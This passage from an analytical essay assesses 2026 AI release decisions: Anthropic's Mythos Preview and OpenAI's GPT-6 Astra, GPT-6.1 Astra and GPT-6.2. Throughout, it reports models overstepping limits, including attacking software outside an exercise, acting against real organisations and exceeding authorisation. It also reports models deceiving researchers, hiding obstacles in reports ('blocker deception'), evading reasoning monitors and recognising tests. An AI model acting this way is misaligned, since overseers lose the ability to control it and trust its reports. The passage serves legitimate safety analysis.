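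A court would protect companies against arbitrary decisions. But the government would have to make the case against release, whereas under the November proposal the developer would have to justify release once its model had crossed a threshold. When the evidence is as inconclusive as Larch's single passed test, a court could allow a release that the November proposal would block.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

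Hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how much more capable than people AI systems may become. It argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor the model.

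OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16. The company has published its own models' progress on this measure, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between companies.

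Companies divide text into pieces differently, so their perplexity scores can't be compared directly. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16. If it predicted each word as two halves, and gave each half a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, although the whole word would still have a probability of 1/16. A regulator could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character and making every company use the same secret text.

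Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same score even if only one could plan and carry out a long attack, so OpenAI would also use other evaluations. The proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have, so for now a company that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards would face no penalty under it.

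## Three decisions of 2026, judged by the criteria

Anthropic and OpenAI made three well-known release decisions in 2026, when no shared limits bound them. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions in early September and shelved an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of that month. The companies explained their decisions in their own terms, so some answers to the four questions about danger, speed, ability gained on release and power to stop must be inferred.

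### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it would not release Mythos Preview publicly because the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. Instead, it gave the model to selected partners through a programme called Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

The stated danger was misuse. AISI's simulations supported that concern, since Mythos Preview could take full control of an undefended company network by itself. The simulations don't show how fast the model could cause mass harm. But fixes to widely used software often take weeks to write and install, so the response would have been slow even if Anthropic had cut off an attacker's account within minutes.

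General release would also have given attackers access to skill they lacked while the model stayed inside Anthropic, because anyone with an account could have used it. That advantage would have been temporary, since OpenAI was close to finishing a similar model, though it planned to restrict that one too.

Anthropic could still end a partner's access, but the partner would know about any flaws it had already seen. Limiting access to a small group of known partners made a leak less likely and easier to trace.

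But the decision also meant lost sales, and ordinary users went without the benefits. Glasswing preserved part of the benefit to defenders, but how much depends on repairs, since finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Suppose the partners find 2,000 flaws and the software's makers repair 150 a week. After eight weeks they have repaired 1,200, and 800 remain. If only 70% of sites have installed each repair, the average site still has 800 + 0.3 × 1,200 = 1,160 flaws, more than half the original number. A two-month head start therefore gives much less protection if nobody helps slower organisations install repairs.

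On 9 June, about two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Fable 5 had built-in filters that Mythos 5, its counterpart for invited partners, lacked. Anthropic had not concluded that the ability was harmless, but the filters let it offer the rest of the model while withholding most of that ability from the public. Competition had also changed, since OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-5.6 was reportedly about as capable.

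A gap in the filters led to the suspension of Fable 5 three days after its release. If Anthropic's later comparison with weaker models is right, though, the gap gave attackers little that those models couldn't.

Critics objected mainly to Anthropic choosing the partners, and less to its caution. A hospital chain or small software project outside the programme had no say in whether it got help. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now reserve their most cyber-capable versions for vetted users. The versions ordinary companies can buy are therefore somewhat less capable than the best the developers have.

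A restricted list of users also does little to prevent loss of control. In AISI's July exercise, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations although no malicious user was involved. Mythos 5 is a later model, so the result can't show what Mythos Preview would have done. But the exercise suggests that trusted partners need protection from a model's inclinations as well as from each other's misuse.

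### GPT-6 Astra: the evidence of danger

OpenAI had only a few days of test results when it first treated Astra as possibly Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that level, and announced this the next day. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployment and the largest training runs, and had not covered all training that involved tools.

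The tests that followed were more demanding than practice questions. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find unknown flaws and build a working attack. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra, which could direct up to 64 helper agents, succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Its attack on a hardened operating system took less than 12 hours in all.

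Astra's perfect score on a public test of building attacks was less informative, because OpenAI suspected that the model had learned some of the answers in training. The evidence was a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unreported flaws.

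The outside firm Irregular found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for Sol, but Astra solved none of the seven hardest. It succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, but in only 52% of the tasks that tested whether it could avoid detection. The 52% may matter most for a release decision, because defenders may still be able to stop an attack they notice early.

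OpenAI's tests of inclination were reassuring. One test imitated the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack by giving models nearly impossible security tasks and placing a tempting but forbidden target nearby. Across several versions, Sol went after the target between 48% and 60% of the time, and Astra never did. In another test, models could find a message board where other agents seemed to be communicating. In the runs where it found the board, Sol tried to communicate 84% of the time and took an unauthorised action 52% of the time. Astra tried to communicate in 27% of such runs and took no unauthorised action.

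In AISI's simulation, by contrast, Astra sometimes attacked software outside its exercise. Forkast adds that the testing group Apollo Research found signs that Astra had detected that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when reasoning at length. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI amended its report to warn that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The warning was correct, but readers needed it on the day of the release.

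### GPT-6 Astra: speed, access and control

OpenAI planned for three kinds of catastrophic cyberattack: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, one that disrupts critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asked whether Astra reduced the skill, time or money an attacker would need. Its public summary gives no estimate of how long the harm itself would take.

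The browser test offers a partial answer. Preparing the attack took forty-one hours, which gives OpenAI time to notice if the work is done on its servers. Once the attack exists, though, an attacker can run it without Astra. It might then spread in hours, while users take weeks to update their browsers. OpenAI's safeguards therefore have to work during preparation, as they would for a biological weapon.

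OpenAI answered the third question mainly by giving most users a version that refuses the dangerous work. Vetted defenders can apply for a more permissive version, called Daybreak Blue. The table shows how often each version of Astra completed the work in OpenAI's tests.

| Task | Standard version | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an attack to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test an organisation's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

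Both versions run on the same model, so the difference measures how much the restrictions block. Even Daybreak Blue completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests beyond its intended purpose.

On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can keep trying after a refusal. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The prompts were also written to defeat older models, so someone who studied Astra might do better. However, OpenAI ran this test without the separate filters that check requests and answers in its products. Four private firms attacked the model with its filters in place and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new methods, which it then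 tried to block.

To keep the power to stop Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can automatically pause or end a task. The monitor works alongside the model instead of approving each step, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests from outside software, it can send an alert but can't connect the steps into one task or pause that task.

The most serious criticism of the release concerned this monitor, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's did. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company called the decline serious, but also said that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra*,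 Gonzales (2026) described an uncomfortable trade-off, in which OpenAI calls the model better aligned just as researchers can see less of its reasoning.

Forkast reports that two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, publicly expressed deep concern. It also reports that Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, warned that this kind of monitoring could become useless if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In Astra's favour, Forkast notes that monitors that check only actions worked better on Astra than on Sol. Such monitors may catch a forbidden act as it happens, but they give less warning than a written plan would.

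### GPT-6 Astra: the choice and what followed

OpenAI expected release to bring large benefits and large sales. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model completes computer tasks in about 47% less time than Sol and succeeds more often. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new revenue chief. This gave the company a commercial reason both to offer defenders the strongest version and to be optimistic about its safeguards.

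OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and outside developers access within days. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and Daybreak Blue members were to get them next. The company accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by defenders.

The case for this release rested on the third and fourth questions. OpenAI had already conceded that Astra was dangerous. It argued that ordinary users would not get the dangerous ability and that, if they did, the company could detect and stop them or the model. The misuse tests support this argument fairly well. It is less convincing for loss of control, because AISI's results contradicted OpenAI's and the company had become less able to read the model's reasoning.

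The first stage also lasted only a few days, too short to reveal rare faults. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, which gave the model more time to act.

On 27 October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model at the same Critical level. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the model went to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers, with the protections built for Astra. OpenAI says Terra matches Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token, the unit of text users pay for. The lower price helps hospitals and small firms, but it also lets an attacker who gets past the safeguards make ten times as many attempts for the same money, so protections that were adequate for Astra may not be adequate for Terra.

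### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

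*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks during testing. Jain may have been describing the same behaviour in milder words. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a high standard or failed badly.

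Suppose Larch meets an obstacle in 1,000 repair jobs. A cautious version gives up on 400 of them and exceeds its permissions in 2. A more persistent version gives up on 100 but exceeds its permissions in 12. The persistent version therefore finishes 300 more repairs and takes 10 more unauthorised actions. Switching to the persistent version is worthwhile only if the average unauthorised action does less harm than 30 finished repairs do good. That may be true if Larch opens a file it shouldn't, but not if it disables a backup system that patients depend on.

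Persistence and restraint don't always conflict. A model can stop and ask a person, which takes time but leaves the job unfinished only if nobody answers. If OpenAI's tests are right, the company had also made Astra more restrained than Sol without making it less capable. Jain's trade-off is therefore a limit of the training methods OpenAI had in September, and better methods might reduce it.

Poor reporting makes overstepping more dangerous, because users can't correct what they don't know about. If a model exceeds its permissions in 1% of jobs and admits it 90% of the time, one job in 1,000 contains a hidden violation. If it admits only half of its violations, five jobs in 1,000 do. The second fault Jain named therefore affected the power to stop the model as well as the model's inclination.

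Low rates of misbehaviour also matter more in a product than in a laboratory. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released on 22 September, was flagged 42 times for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 50,319 internal coding tasks, or about 830 times per million tasks. None of these cases reached the most severe level, but by the rule of three, the true rate of the most severe cases could still be as high as 60 per million tasks. If public use resembled the simulation, a popular agent could quickly produce that many cases.

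OpenAI's remarks to the press mostly did not address the other criteria. GPT-6.1 Astra improved on a model already at the Critical level, so its cyber capability was probably at least as great. If so, it could have carried out a harmful act as fast as Astra could. Release would have connected the model to users' files, accounts and applications, where exceeding its authorisation would do damage. OpenAI could have withdrawn the model from its own servers, as it could with Astra.

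Holding the model back cost fairly little, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement. If GPT-6.1 were worth $5 billion a year more than its predecessor, a 50-day delay would cost about $0.7 billion. A modest added risk would outweigh that loss, even though the same risk might have been acceptable for the first model of its kind.

OpenAI had reasons to delay the model besides the test results. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a few days after the company had paused training because its agents had exceeded their instructions. Releasing a model with the same fault that week would have been hard to defend. Jain's explanation may still be true, but the timing makes the decision weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without outside scrutiny.

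Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but not the way OpenAI had made it. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called it a welcome sign but told reporters that independent, government-approved regulators should check safety too. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called for independent tests, saying the companies had proved that the public can't rely solely on them. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, thought it "kind of crazy" that companies kept developing such capabilities after months of incidents. Shelving a release doesn't address that objection, since OpenAI had already built the model and could still use it internally.

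OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had established stronger safeguards in the meantime.

GPT-6.2 had not clearly fixed GPT-6.1's problem with honest reporting. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which is probably the company's name for this behaviour. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved model, so GPT-6.2 may still report more honestly than GPT-6.1 did. But honest reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, and the company released its replacement with a known weakness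 in the same area.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also more capable. It was the first model released by OpenAI to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitors and showed more signs of recognising tests. Thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is falling behind. This is plausible, because a model that recognises more tests should score better even if its behaviour outside them stays the same.

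### What decided each case

Capability alone can't explain the three outcomes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it had rated the model Critical, then withheld an improved version because of how it behaved. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what attackers could do with it, and released a similar model once it had filters. The developers' ability to stop a model doesn't explain the outcomes either, since all three models stayed on servers that their developers or partners controlled. But that ability made each decision easier to correct. If OpenAI had planned to publish Astra's weights, users could have removed both the refusals and the monitor, and its case for release would have failed.

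In the table, "published" means the developer or an outside tester stated the answer, "inferred" means the answer follows from other evidence, and "missing" means the public explanation of the decision left it out.

| Question | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it dangerous? | Published: yes, through its skill at finding software flaws | Published: yes in capability; tests of inclination conflict | Published: it exceeded its authorisation and reported its work poorly. Inferred: capability at least equal to Astra's |
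| Could it cause mass harm within the response time? | Inferred: probably, because repairs take weeks | Published: 12 to 41 hours to prepare an attack. Missing: how fast the harm would spread | Missing. Inferred: about as fast as Astra |
| Would release give it the ability? | Inferred: yes, by giving attackers a tool they lacked | Published: the standard version withholds most of the cyber ability. Inferred: some attackers would get past the safeguards | Missing. Inferred: yes, through users' accounts and applications |
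| Would stopping it be beyond its keepers' power? | Inferred: no for access, yes for flaws already revealed | Published: OpenAI can pause most tasks, but harm may come first | Missing. Inferred: as for Astra, but poor reporting would delay discovery |
| What seems to have decided the case | The ability that release would give attackers | Confidence that safeguards would withhold that ability and stop misuse | The model's inclination, when a safer predecessor was already available |
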